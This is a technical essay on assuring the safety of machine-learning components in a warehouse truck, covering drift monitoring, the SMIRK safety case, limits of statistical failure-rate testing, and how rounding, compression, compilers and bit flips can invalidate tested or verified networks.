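In concept drift, the correct answer for a given input changes. TR 5469 gives the example of a safe distance between a machine and its operator when the machine becomes faster. The truck's depth network is fairly immune to this, since two metres remain two metres. But suppose another truck has a network that decides directly when to stop, and it has learned to stop 1.0 m from a person. At 1 m/s the truck needs 0.40 m to stop and leaves a gap of 0.60 m. If the operator raises the speed to 2 m/s, it needs 1.20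 m and hits the person, although the images look exactly as before. (TR 5469 also states that a change in the inputs accompanies concept drift, which contradicts its own example.)

The two kinds of drift need different monitoring. For data drift, software can compare inputs with the training data without knowing any true distance. If the daily average brightness was always between 112 and 128 during data collection and drops to 96 after the camera change, the software raises an alarm. Out-of-distribution detection applies the same idea to single images, looking for those that do not resemble the training data. Ullrich and colleagues describe such detection as a continuous check of the assumptions hidden in the data.

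Comparing inputs cannot reveal concept drift if the inputs have not changed, so the operator has to monitor results, for instance by recording the gap that remains after each stop. At 1.5 m/s the truck needs 0.75 m to stop, so the gap shrinks from 0.60 m to 0.25 m. That would be a clear warning before anyone raises the speed further. For classifiers, the early drift detection method, which TR 5469 mentions, checks whether errors occur closer together than before.

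Monitoring results may require changes to the safety argument. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes updating confidence in the argument during operation. Subjective logic suits this purpose because it distinguishes evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) similarly calculates confidence values for the safety argument of an object detector in an automated parking system. After an alarm, someone still has to stop the truck, restrict its use or retrain the network, and a retrained network needs new safety evidence.

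### SMIRK, a complete safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, a system that brakes a car about to hit a pedestrian. SMIRK exists only in a simulator. A radar detects objects, and if a collision is less than four seconds away, a network with about 7.5 million parameters checks the camera image for a pedestrian.

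The team followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and integration into the complete system. Each stage produces part of the argument, and together they require 34 documents and other items of evidence. The stages may repeat. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), which adapts AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error, describes how developers may have to return to the data if verification reveals an unmet requirement.

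SMIRK's hazard analysis identified two hazards: failing to brake for a pedestrian and braking hard for something else. The team considered a missed pedestrian more severe but easier to control, since the driver can still brake but cannot counteract sudden automatic braking. They limited the operating domain to a rural road in clear daylight, with a maximum speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

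They generated data with eight human figures, each in 616 scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances, and with five simple shapes such as cones. They kept the data sets independent by using different figures in each. The development data contained two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, and the verification data contained a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. Engineers who had not worked on the network carried out the verification.

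On its own, the network mistook too many objects for pedestrians. The team therefore added an anomaly detector, a second network that compresses the image of the detected object and then reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the object is unlike those in the training data, and the car then does not brake. The table gives the results on the 208,884 images in the verification data.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
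|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% or 3% (see below) | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest error in a pedestrian's position was 12.8 cm, well within the limit of 50 cm. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but that conclusion is open to doubt. The written requirement allows at most 1% of runs of five images to have more than one miss, but they use a limit of 3% in their results. With the anomaly detector, SMIRK meets only the 3% limit.

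The anomaly detector also shows how a remedy for one hazard can aggravate another. It nearly eliminated false detections but raised the number of misses within 50 m from 165 to 2,927. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 involve the construction worker. Since all three figures went through the same scenarios, about 31,000 of the images within 50 m show the worker, so the miss rate for the worker is more than 8%, above the limit of 7%. The average over all three figures hides this. A likely explanation is that nobody in the training data wore work clothes, so the anomaly detector treated the worker as an unfamiliar object. The warehouse truck should instead stop for unfamiliar objects.

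For tests of the whole system, the team reduced 2,430 combinations of conditions to 25 scenarios with pedestrians and described the result as pairwise coverage. But 25 scenarios cannot cover every pair of the listed attributes, because six pedestrian figures and five walking directions already make 30 pairs. The published scenarios contain 21 of these. Some of the missing pairs may not lead to a collision, but a child walking straight towards the car can, and no scenario includes this case.

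SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios and avoided 23 collisions. The four scenarios with the construction worker did not reveal the problem with the anomaly detector. In the only scenario where a person ran straight towards the car, starting 20 m away, the car slowed only from 16 m/s to 15.99 m/s before hitting them. The car had about a second before impact, and a second of hard braking would normally reduce the speed much more. The test still passed because it required only braking, not avoiding the person.

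The results don't transfer directly to a real car, and the team warns against using SMIRK in one. The simulated scenes contain almost no variation beyond what the scripts specify, so the network saw very few kinds of objects other than pedestrians. But the team published the data, the code and the detailed results, so outsiders can check its claims. This openness is rare, and the project's industrial partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability.

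Later publications extend the approach to other systems. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), on networks that combine vision, language and driving actions, lists earlier work on Baidu's Apollo driving software and on small autonomous vehicles from Quanser. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues apply a related method to a driverless regional train in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024). They start from a list of known problems with AI, such as inaccurate labels and lack of robustness, and turn each into requirements that are either met or not. Some requirements are numerical limits, while others call for judgement, for example that a certain number of independent experts approve the network's design.

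### Does a good process show what a network has learned?

All this evidence may fail to show what a particular network has learned. If developers train two networks on the same data, with the same procedure but different random starting weights, the records of data and process are identical. Yet one network may recognise crouching workers by their bodies and the other by the yellow line beside them. Schnitzer and colleagues consider it impossible to guarantee that such a model behaves as intended in every situation. Clause 9.3.2 of TR 5469 similarly states that even well-designed data do not guarantee that training produces the intended behaviour.

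People usually defend process evidence for ordinary software by arguing that nobody has a better measure for rare failures. This defence is weaker for neural networks, because reviewers can't read them as they can read a program.

The indirect route includes tests of the finished network, and developers can use the attributes to choose those tests. If they know that most crouching workers in the data kneel beside a yellow line, they can photograph workers in aisles without lines and see whether the estimates get worse. This would expose a network that relies on the line, regardless of what the records contain. Measurements on the finished SMIRK system also revealed the problem with the construction worker, but only after someone separated the results by figure.

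This answer works for attributes that someone has thought of. If nobody suspects the yellow line, the developers may never vary it, and a network that relies on it can pass every test. Diverse data, field monitoring and guards reduce this risk but do not eliminate it. Process evidence is therefore most useful for showing that the tests can be trusted, for instance that the test images were independent and the labels correct. It cannot replace the tests. If developers retrain with the same data and settings but new random starting weights, they have to test the resulting network again.

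## What failure rate testing can support

Developers who have to test every retrained network need to know how many tests are enough. A safety integrity level might help them decide, because its target is a number. At SIL 2, for instance, the truck's protective stop must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. Developers could try to check this by running the truck and counting dangerous failures.

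Since a network fails only on certain inputs, its failure probability depends on how often those inputs arrive. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* defines it as the long-run share of wrong responses when inputs occur as often as they do in use:

p = Σ Pr(x) · e(x)

Here Pr(x) is the probability of input x, and e(x) is 1 if the response to x is wrong and 0 otherwise. For the truck, e(x) should be 1 only for errors that prevent a necessary stop. Suppose the network fails for every person who crouches in dim light and for nobody else. If one encounter in 1,000 involves such a person, p is 0.001. If the operator then installs dimmer lamps and the share rises to one in 200, p rises to 0.005, although the network's weights have not changed.

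### Counting tests without a failure

If a function fails with probability p at each demand, and the demands are independent, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01 and n = 299, this is 0.0495. A function that fails on 1% or more of demands therefore has less than a 5% chance of passing all 299 tests. If it does pass them all, statisticians express the result as 95% confidence that p is below 0.01. With 298 tests, a function with p = 0.01 would still have a slightly greater than 5% chance of passing them all.

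For a function that works continuously and fails at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of no failure in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 0.05 gives λT = ln 20 ≈ 3.0, so at 95% confidence

λ ≤ 3 / T

To support a dangerous failure rate below one in a million per hour, one truck must run 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, which is 342 years of nonstop operation. Supporting a rate below one in ten million would take 3,420 years. A fleet of a hundred trucks that each run 5,000 hours a year would need six years for the less strict target, and meanwhile people would rely on a stop that nobody had yet shown to meet it. A single failure would raise the requirement for that target from 3.0 to about 4.7 million hours.

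Annex D of IEC 61508-7, which covers the statistical evaluation of existing software, contains a table of such numbers. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give figures that are ten times lower:

| Level | Demands, Ladkin and Littlewood | Demands, Annex D | Hours, Ladkin and Littlewood | Hours, Annex D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 300 | 3 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10⁶ |
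| SIL 2 | 300 | 3,000 | 3 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 3 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁹ |

Each level covers a band of failure rates. Ladkin and Littlewood calculate how many tests are needed to show that the failure rate is below the band's upper limit. Annex D gives the number needed to show that it is below the lower limit, which is effectively the evidence needed for the next level up. All the figures are for 95% confidence. 99% confidence takes about 50% more tests, because the number of tests is proportional to ln 100 (4.6) instead of ln 20 (3.0).

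The choice of formula can matter even more. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, uses Hoeffding's inequality. This formula also works for scores between 0 and 1, but it is very cautious when failures are rare. Even with no failures, it takes about 15,000 tests to support a failure rate limit of 0.01, fifty times as many as the direct calculation requires. The proposal acknowledges that developers might have to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough.

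Functions that people seldom need are much easier to test. If a shut-off valve has a target of 0.01 per demand, engineers can stage 299 overpressures on a test rig in a few days. The truck's stop is harder to test. If people cross its path four times an hour, one failure in a million hours corresponds to one in 4 million encounters, and the developers need 12 million encounters without a failure. Staging one every 30 seconds with volunteers would be thirty times faster than waiting for people to walk past, but it would still take 100,000 hours, or about eleven years for one truck.

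### Why video frames are not separate tests

A camera that takes 30 images per second records 300 images of a worker in ten seconds, one more than the 299 tests in the calculation. But the images are nearly identical, so if the network misjudges the worker's dark coat in one, it will probably do so in almost all of them. In the extreme case, where all 300 results are bound to be the same, the video counts as one test, and passing it supports only the claim that the function fails in less than 95% of demands.

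For intermediate cases, survey statisticians have a rule of thumb that divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of related items in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. With 300 videos of 300 images each and a correlation of 0.5, the 90,000 images are equivalent to about 600 independent ones. The rule concerns averages and is only a guide for very rare failures. SMIRK's verification data contained 208,884 images but only three human figures, so they support a claim about people in general far less than the number of images suggests.

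According to Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, a valid test needs a defined starting state, a definite outcome, a constant probability of success, and independence from earlier tests. In one of his examples, a one-byte counter keeps its value between runs, so a run that starts with the counter at 0 succeeds, but one that starts at 255 causes an overflow and fails. The truck's program for tracking people also retains state between runs, so testers should restart it before each test.

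For the truck, a whole encounter is a better test than a single image. An encounter begins when a person comes into range and ends when the truck either stops in time or fails to. Testing whole encounters also fits the hazard, since one bad depth image may do no harm if the next one arrives 33 milliseconds later. The encounters still have to involve different people, because ten volunteers who each walk past thirty times do not provide 300 independent tests.

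Machine learning developers often train many networks and keep the one with the best test results, which can also invalidate the bound. Suppose they train 20 networks that each fail in 1% of demands. If their failures are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes all 299 tests. The bound holds only if the developers choose the network first and then test it on new encounters.

### Tests that differ from use

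An operational profile describes how often each kind of demand occurs in use. The 299 tests support a bound of 0.01 only for the profile from which the testers drew them. Suppose 2% of real demands fall outside the tested conditions, perhaps because nobody tested on wet floors, and the function fails in half of those. The bound becomes

0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0198

The untested 2% contribute more than half of this total. Further tests on dry floors could reduce the first term, but not the second, which is 0.01.

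Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the profile in future use must be identical, not merely similar, to the tested one. In some programs, a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode in which the program stops performing its normal function. If this combination never occurs in the recorded history but does occur at a new customer's site, the program will fail there, although the two profiles differ in a single point. Under clause 10.2.5 of TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the test data need only be "sufficiently similar" to the data in use.

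The lower the permitted failure probability, the more closely the tested demands must match those in operation. If a share δ of demands differs from the tested mix, the failure probability can rise by at most δ. A mismatch of one demand in 1,000 hardly matters for a limit of 0.01. For the truck's limit of one failure in 4 million encounters, a mismatch of one encounter in a million could cause four times the permitted failures. At such low rates, Ladkin and Littlewood's strict rule is right for practical purposes, but nobody knows a warehouse well enough to satisfy it.

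The testers also have to notice every failure. If a truck passes too close to someone and nobody records it, that hour is wrongly counted as failure-free. When observers catch only half of the failures, 3 million hours without a recorded failure support a limit of two failures per million hours instead of one.

### The case against testing for very low rates

Two papers from 1993 showed how quickly such testing becomes impossible as the permitted failure rate falls. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, its mean time to failure would be about 10¹⁰ hours, so a test that runs until the first failure would last 1.1 million years on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

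They also examined whether repairing faults during testing and extrapolating the improvement would help. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. At ten inputs per second, the flight system would need a failure probability of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. Even if the trend continued perfectly, the program would need 23 repairs, and finding the last of these faults would take about 340,000 years.

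Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* why successive repairs improve reliability less and less. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and those that remain cause failures only rarely. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

They prefer to start from an observer's prior belief, a probability for each possible failure rate before the test, and update it with the results. If the observer has no relevant knowledge, a program that has run for t₀ hours without a failure has a probability of t₀ / (t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. After 3 million hours without a failure, the chance of another 3 million is therefore only one half.

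A good development process does not make up for the limits of testing either. If a method has produced n sufficiently reliable systems in n attempts, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next system will not be reliable enough.

### Getting more from fewer tests

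Strong prior evidence reduces the number of tests needed. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a function never fails and otherwise expects it to fail in 1% of demands. After 100 tests without a failure, the assessor can be 96% sure. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 293 tests to reach 95%, almost as many as someone with no prior opinion. The reduction therefore depends on justifying the 90%, which probably nobody can do for a new kind of network in a new warehouse.

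Conservative Bayesian inference does not require a complete prior. The assessor states a few beliefs, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits them. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that the guaranteed result can be as low as zero, which is a sign that the stated beliefs were too vague. By contrast, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) starts by treating all failure probabilities as equally likely. After 299 successes, this gives an average estimate of 1/301, or about 0.0033. This is a best guess, so developers should not present it as a limit with 95% confidence.

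Proof can also replace some of the tests. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines an exact analysis of some program paths with random tests of the rest. If a proof covers 90% of demands and the overall limit is 0.001, the remaining 10% may fail at a rate of up to 0.01. Showing that they stay within this limit takes 299 tests drawn from those demands, compared with 2,995 tests without the proof. This could work for a network with a few physical inputs, such as ACAS Xu, but nobody can supply such a proof for the truck's camera images.

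Another approach, suggested in Clause 10.2.5, is to include rare but severe events in the tests in proportion to their risk instead of their frequency. If 1% of the people in the truck's path are crouching, 299 ordinary tests will include about three of them, and three successes support only an upper limit of 63% on the failure rate for crouching people. With 299 tests of crouching people alone, the limit is 1%. The clause does not mention that the results then need converting back to reflect how often these events occur in actual use. Suppose half of 200 tests involve crouching people, and the truck fails in only four tests, all with crouching people. The raw failure rate is 2%, but the estimate for actual use is 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.04%. Only the second figure is comparable with a SIL target, which is based on the number of dangerous failures, not weighted by severity.

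Simulation makes it practical to run very many tests. A thousand simulators running at ten times normal speed would cover 3 million hours in less than two weeks. They would also provide the true distance to every simulated person, and nobody could get hurt. Under TR 5469, developers should show that the simulator suits the purpose, can reveal faults, works correctly and reproduces reality accurately. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but point out that the doubt then shifts to the simulator and the program that checks the results.

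Doubt about the simulator can also be quantified. Suppose the developers repeat 299 real encounters in the simulator and the outcomes agree every time. At 95% confidence, the simulator could still be wrong in up to 1% of encounters. If it then shows one failure in 10 million encounters, the real rate could still be close to 1%, because the possible error is far larger than the simulated rate. To show with the same confidence that the simulator is wrong in at most one in 4 million encounters, the developers would need 12 million real encounters for comparison, which is the test they wanted to avoid. Simulation is therefore much better at finding failures than at proving that they are rare.

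Statistical testing has worked for modest failure rate targets. The software-based protection system of the British nuclear reactor Sizewell B was allowed to fail on at most one in 1,000 demands, and it had a hard-wired backup. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) reports that engineers eventually used statistical testing to show with high confidence that the system met this target.

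### May software failures count as random?

Some engineers reject the whole approach. In a 2015 mailing-list exchange, Tudor agreed that a program's environment is random but argued that the program itself is not, and so has no reliability. Littlewood (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, offered to speak instead of the reliability of the software and its environment as a pair. The definition of p at the start of this section applies to such a pair, which in principle removes the objection.

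The practical objections are harder to dismiss. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, note that IEC 61508 allows statistical evaluation, while DO-178C, the aviation guidance, does not allow failure rates to be derived from software levels. They give the example of a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure, then fails on 29 February 2020. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the testers should have sampled the dates on which people would use the program, and that misuse of a method is no reason to give it up.

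The example also makes the numbers look worse than they are. At 95% confidence, 35,040 hours without a failure show only that the failure rate is at most one in about 11,700 hours, or 16 months. A failure every four years is well within that limit. The main danger is that all copies fail on the same day, which a calculation that assumes independent failures does not account for. If a defect made every run fail from 2030 onwards, no amount of testing before then would reveal it.

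Annex D recommends its approach particularly for operating systems, compilers and library modules, which encourages misuse. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client with 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system, apparently more than enough for SIL 3. But an operating system retains information while it runs, so a single test lasts from start-up to shutdown, and its input is everything that arrives in between, including when it arrives. The same sequence will hardly ever occur twice, so nobody can show that future use will have the same profile. A depth network that processes each image separately is a better candidate for this approach. The draft third edition of Part 7 revises Annex D with new explanations and examples, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3*.

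Clause 10.2.5 of TR 5469 recommends treating an AI system as a mathematical model with probabilistic behaviour. It states that testing can give a confidence interval for the error rate under a given distribution of inputs, but no hard upper limit. This is reasonable for neural networks, since their developers have neither a readable program nor a complete specification to rely on instead.

Daniels and Tudor's strictest condition also causes the most difficulty for learned models. After any change to the software, the count of hours starts again unless someone can justify keeping the earlier results. Retraining makes that hard to justify because it can change every weight. If the operator of a hundred trucks retrains the network every month, each version accumulates about 42,000 hours. Even without a failure, that supports only an upper limit of 7 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, which is too high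 for SIL 1.

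## Failures that arise between the algorithm, the model and the hardware

Changes other than retraining can also invalidate earlier test results. Between training and service, developers shrink the truck's network, convert it to run on another processor and write software that prepares its input images. Each step may pass its own check and still contribute to a failure that appears only when all the parts run together.

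### Why the order of addition matters

Computers keep a limited number of significant digits and round after every operation. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and −1,000. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then subtracts 1,000 and gets 0. If it adds 1,000 and −1,000 first, it gets 4.

Computers mostly use floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. The 32-bit format has 24 significant binary digits, so it cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is therefore 0 in 32-bit arithmetic but 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. A unit in a neural network may add thousands of products. A GPU splits such sums among many small processors, and the order of addition depends on the hardware, the library and sometimes chance.

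The resulting differences are usually tiny. In the helicopter test by Valot and colleagues, they were below one millionth. Differences this small matter if a result lies almost exactly on a limit, or if a proof allows for no difference.

### Proofs that rounding broke

Most proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that this assumption can make a proof fail. Jia and Rinard trained small networks to classify handwritten digits and small colour photographs. The verifier MIPVerify then certified, for particular images, that no slight change to the pixels could alter the classification. Jia and Rinard searched for slight changes that would alter it despite the certificate.

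They dimmed each image until the verifier would only just certify it and had the verifier calculate the most dangerous permitted change. They then repeatedly altered the pixels at random, by about two ten-millionths of the brightness range at a time, to see whether the classification would change. With 32 images from each data set and five implementations of convolution from the PyTorch framework, the classification changed in 82 of 320 cases. One implementation, which is faster but makes larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

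The verifier had checked the model without accounting for the arithmetic the model actually runs with, and an ordinary test of that arithmetic would have found only negligible deviations. The verifier itself rounds numbers, so its own rounding errors may explain some of the 82 cases. Jia and Rinard also chose images that a camera would rarely produce, but a proof is supposed to cover those too.

Szász and colleagues built a unit that calculates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ and connected it to a digit classifier so that the result determines whether the network works normally or gives wrong answers. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another version was sensitive to the order of addition. On a GPU under PyTorch, it classified 0.11% of images correctly when the GPU processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in groups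 of ten.

The team ran ten configurations of existing verifiers on these networks. All ten missed the dependence on precision and the best-hidden dependence on order, though the latter never took effect in the eight environments where the team ran the network. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such weights, so these results are not evidence that deployed networks often behave this way. They do show that a proof assuming exact numbers does not guarantee how a network will behave on a computer that rounds.

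A proof can cover the truck's computer if the verifier accounts for that computer's precision, rounding and order of operations. Szász and colleagues consider this realistic only if the order of operations is fixed. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and intermediate results to multiples of fixed steps that are large compared with rounding errors, so that every implementation rounds to the same value.

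A third option is to include a margin for computation error in the proof. In the earlier proof that a truck's estimate never exceeds 3.5 m, the maximum was 3.48 m, so the 3.5 m limit still holds if the computation error is guaranteed to stay below 0.02 m. Jia and Rinard warn against choosing such a margin by intuition, because a network may amplify small errors.

### Compression: same score, different answers

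Developers often compress a network because the truck's computer has less memory than the computers they use for training. Quantisation stores the network's weights, and often its intermediate results, with fewer bits, for instance 8 instead of 32. Pruning removes weights that seem unimportant. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 calls for careful analysis of the possible loss of performance (clause 10.3.3). Developers commonly compare average accuracy before and after compression, but this can hide most of the changes in the network's outputs.

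In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six ways of quantising large language models on seven sets of questions. Accuracy changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of the answers "flipped" from correct to wrong or from wrong to correct.

For example, in one of their results, 4-bit quantisation of the model Llama2-70b changed 5.0% of the correct answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones on a multiple-choice test with four options per question. If the original model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, 30 of those answers become wrong. About 53 of the 400 wrong answers also change, and if a third of those change to the right option, 18 become correct. The score falls only from 600 to 588, although 83 answers are different.

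*Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) separates the flips into gains and losses. If f is the share of flips that are gains and N is the number of questions, then

change in score = number of flips × (2f − 1) / N

In the example, 18 of 48 flips are gains, so f is 0.375 and the score changes by 48 × (−0.25) / 1,000 = −0.012. If half the flips are gains, the score does not change, however many flips there are. A newly detected person in one aisle does not make up for a newly missed person in another, so the truck's developers should count the losses separately.

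Dutta and colleagues found that answers change mainly where the model's first choice is barely ahead of its second. These answers were more often wrong to begin with, which explains why gains and losses roughly balance. The number of bits is a poor predictor of how many answers change. For the model Yi-34b, one 8-bit method changed 1.6% of the correct answers and another changed 36.4%. Pruning had a similar effect to quantisation. As the researchers removed more weights from Llama2-13b, accuracy barely changed while flips rose steadily.

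Suppliers do not always report flips, the decisions that change when a model is compressed, but Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found that total variation predicts them well. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the original model gives "person" 0.52 and "pallet" 0.48, and the compressed one gives 0.49 and 0.51, the total variation is (0.03 + 0.03) / 2 = 0.03. Felicio compared 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 language models with the originals, counting the most likely next word or word fragment as the model's decision. The share of decisions that changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times in 95% of cases. An average total variation of 0.03 therefore suggests that about 3% of decisions have changed.

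This is an empirical pattern in language models, not an upper limit, and it did not hold on program code for two of the models. The truck's developers have both versions of their network, so they can compare them directly on every recorded image. Since a depth network outputs distances, they should record how much each distance changes and how often a distance becomes too long.

### Compilers that change the result

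Graph compilers make networks faster by merging and rearranging operations. For instance, a compiler may replace

(0.1x + 0.3 − 0.1) / √1.0

with 0.1x + 0.2, which is the same in algebra. In 64-bit arithmetic, however, 0.3 − 0.1 gives 0.19999999999999998. *ProCerDCL* (2026), which proposes a probabilistic check that treats the compiler as a black box, lists several other optimisations that change rounding, such as reordering loops.

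In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) compiled three image classifiers with three compilers, each for a CPU and a GPU. In all 18 combinations, compilation changed the numerical outputs by less than a millionth, but the compiled networks made the same decisions as the originals on 100 random test images.

A team that stopped there would probably have approved the compilers. But if no decision changes in 100 tests, the team can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 3% of decisions change. Chen and colleagues then examined 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They searched for inputs on which a model's two highest scores nearly tie. For 31 models, they found inputs that the original and compiled versions classify differently.

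These inputs come from a deliberate search, and an answer that changes with a difference of a millionth was hardly reliable before compilation. A truck with a margin of several centimetres can tolerate such differences. The result matters more for a supplier who claims that the compiled network is equivalent to the original, because a test on random images cannot establish equivalence.

Larger deviations can also occur when developers convert a model from one framework to another. *An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment* (2019) describes a digit classifier that developers converted from TensorFlow to CNTK. The results differed only slightly after the first layers, but the original labelled one image as 0 and the converted version labelled it as 8. The study attributes this to small differences that grow from layer to layer. A conversion mistake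 could have the same effect, and in either case comparing only the stored weights might not reveal the deviation.

Some compiler bugs appear only after a certain sequence of calls. Compilers may keep a compiled network in memory for reuse, and a fault in this mechanism can make a result depend on earlier inputs. *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (2026) presents a tool, Rondo, that runs the same input three ways: without compilation, with a fresh compilation, and with a compilation that has already processed other inputs. If only the third result differs, the cause is something the compiler kept from earlier calls. Developers who restart the software before every test would miss this kind of bug.

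### One flipped bit

Hardware faults can also damage a combination of algorithm, model and hardware that worked when it left the factory. If a stray particle flips a bit in the memory that holds the weights, the truck has a different model from the one its developers tested. The processor still calculates correctly, but it uses the altered weights for every image until someone reloads them. If the flip occurs in a processing unit, the model stays intact and one calculation goes wrong, usually for a single image. A checksum over the stored weights can detect the first fault but not the second. If the truck calculates the checksum only at start-up, a weight that changes during the shift goes unnoticed.

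The truck's simple distance rule, 5.0 − 0.010 × row, shows how much depends on which bit flips. The 32-bit format stores a number as one sign bit, eight bits for an exponent E and 23 bits for a fraction:

value = ± (1 + fraction) × 2^(E − 127)

The slope of 0.010 is 1.28 × 2⁻⁷, so E is 120, or 01111000 in binary. Flipping the second bit of E subtracts 64 and leaves 56, which turns the slope into 1.28 × 2⁻⁷¹. The truck then ignores the row and places everyone 5 m away. Other flips have quite different effects on the person at 1.40 m:

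| Flipped bit | Slope | Estimated distance | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 1.40 m | Stops |
| Sign | −0.010 | 8.60 m | Drives on |
| First exponent bit | 3.4 × 10³⁶ | Far below zero | Stops |
| Second exponent bit | 5.4 × 10⁻²² | 5.00 m | Drives on |
| Last exponent bit | 0.020 | −2.20 m | Stops |
| Last fraction bit | 0.010, almost unchanged | 1.40 m | Stops |

Six of the 32 possible flips make the truck drive on. The others make it stop, although some would also stop it when nobody is near.

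The dangerous bits in a large network are often different from those in the simple rule. If one of ten million weights shrinks to almost nothing, the others usually still produce a good estimate, but if it jumps to 10³⁶, it can outweigh all the others. The first exponent bit is therefore the main concern in a network with 32-bit weights, although in the simple rule flipping it causes only needless stops.

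### Is the vulnerability low?

Clause 9.4.4 of TR 5469 states that deep neural networks have low vulnerability to soft errors, which are bit flips that leave no permanent damage. It cites two works, including a 2017 study of how errors spread through the processors that run such networks.

Other studies describe severe damage from very few bit flips. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) reviews experiments in which flipping a single top bit of one weight made a network's output almost random. According to the review, a study by Li and colleagues found that flips in the high exponent bits do disproportionate harm. This is apparently the same 2017 study that TR 5469 cites as evidence of low vulnerability. In its clause on compression, TR 5469 also cites a 2019 paper titled "Bit-flip attack: Crushing neural network with progressive bit search".

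These findings are compatible, because the average effect of a bit flip can be small even if a few bits are critical. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) distinguishes random faults from deliberate attacks and cites an attack that reduced accuracy by up to 99% with a limited number of bit flips. An attacker looks for the critical bits, whereas a stray particle hits them only by chance. Suppose 100 of the 320 million bits in a network with ten million 32-bit weights are critical. If one random bit were flipped in each of a thousand fresh copies of the network, the chance of hitting any critical bit would be 0.03%. The average is therefore the right measure for random hardware failures, but it provides no evidence that a network can withstand attacks.

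Engineers also cannot compare "low" with a safety integrity level, because it is not a number. If bit flips occur in the truck's weight memory once in 10,000 hours, and 1% of them prevent a necessary stop, the rate of dangerous failures is 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per hour. That alone uses up the SIL 2 target for the protective stop, even though 99% of the flips are harmless.

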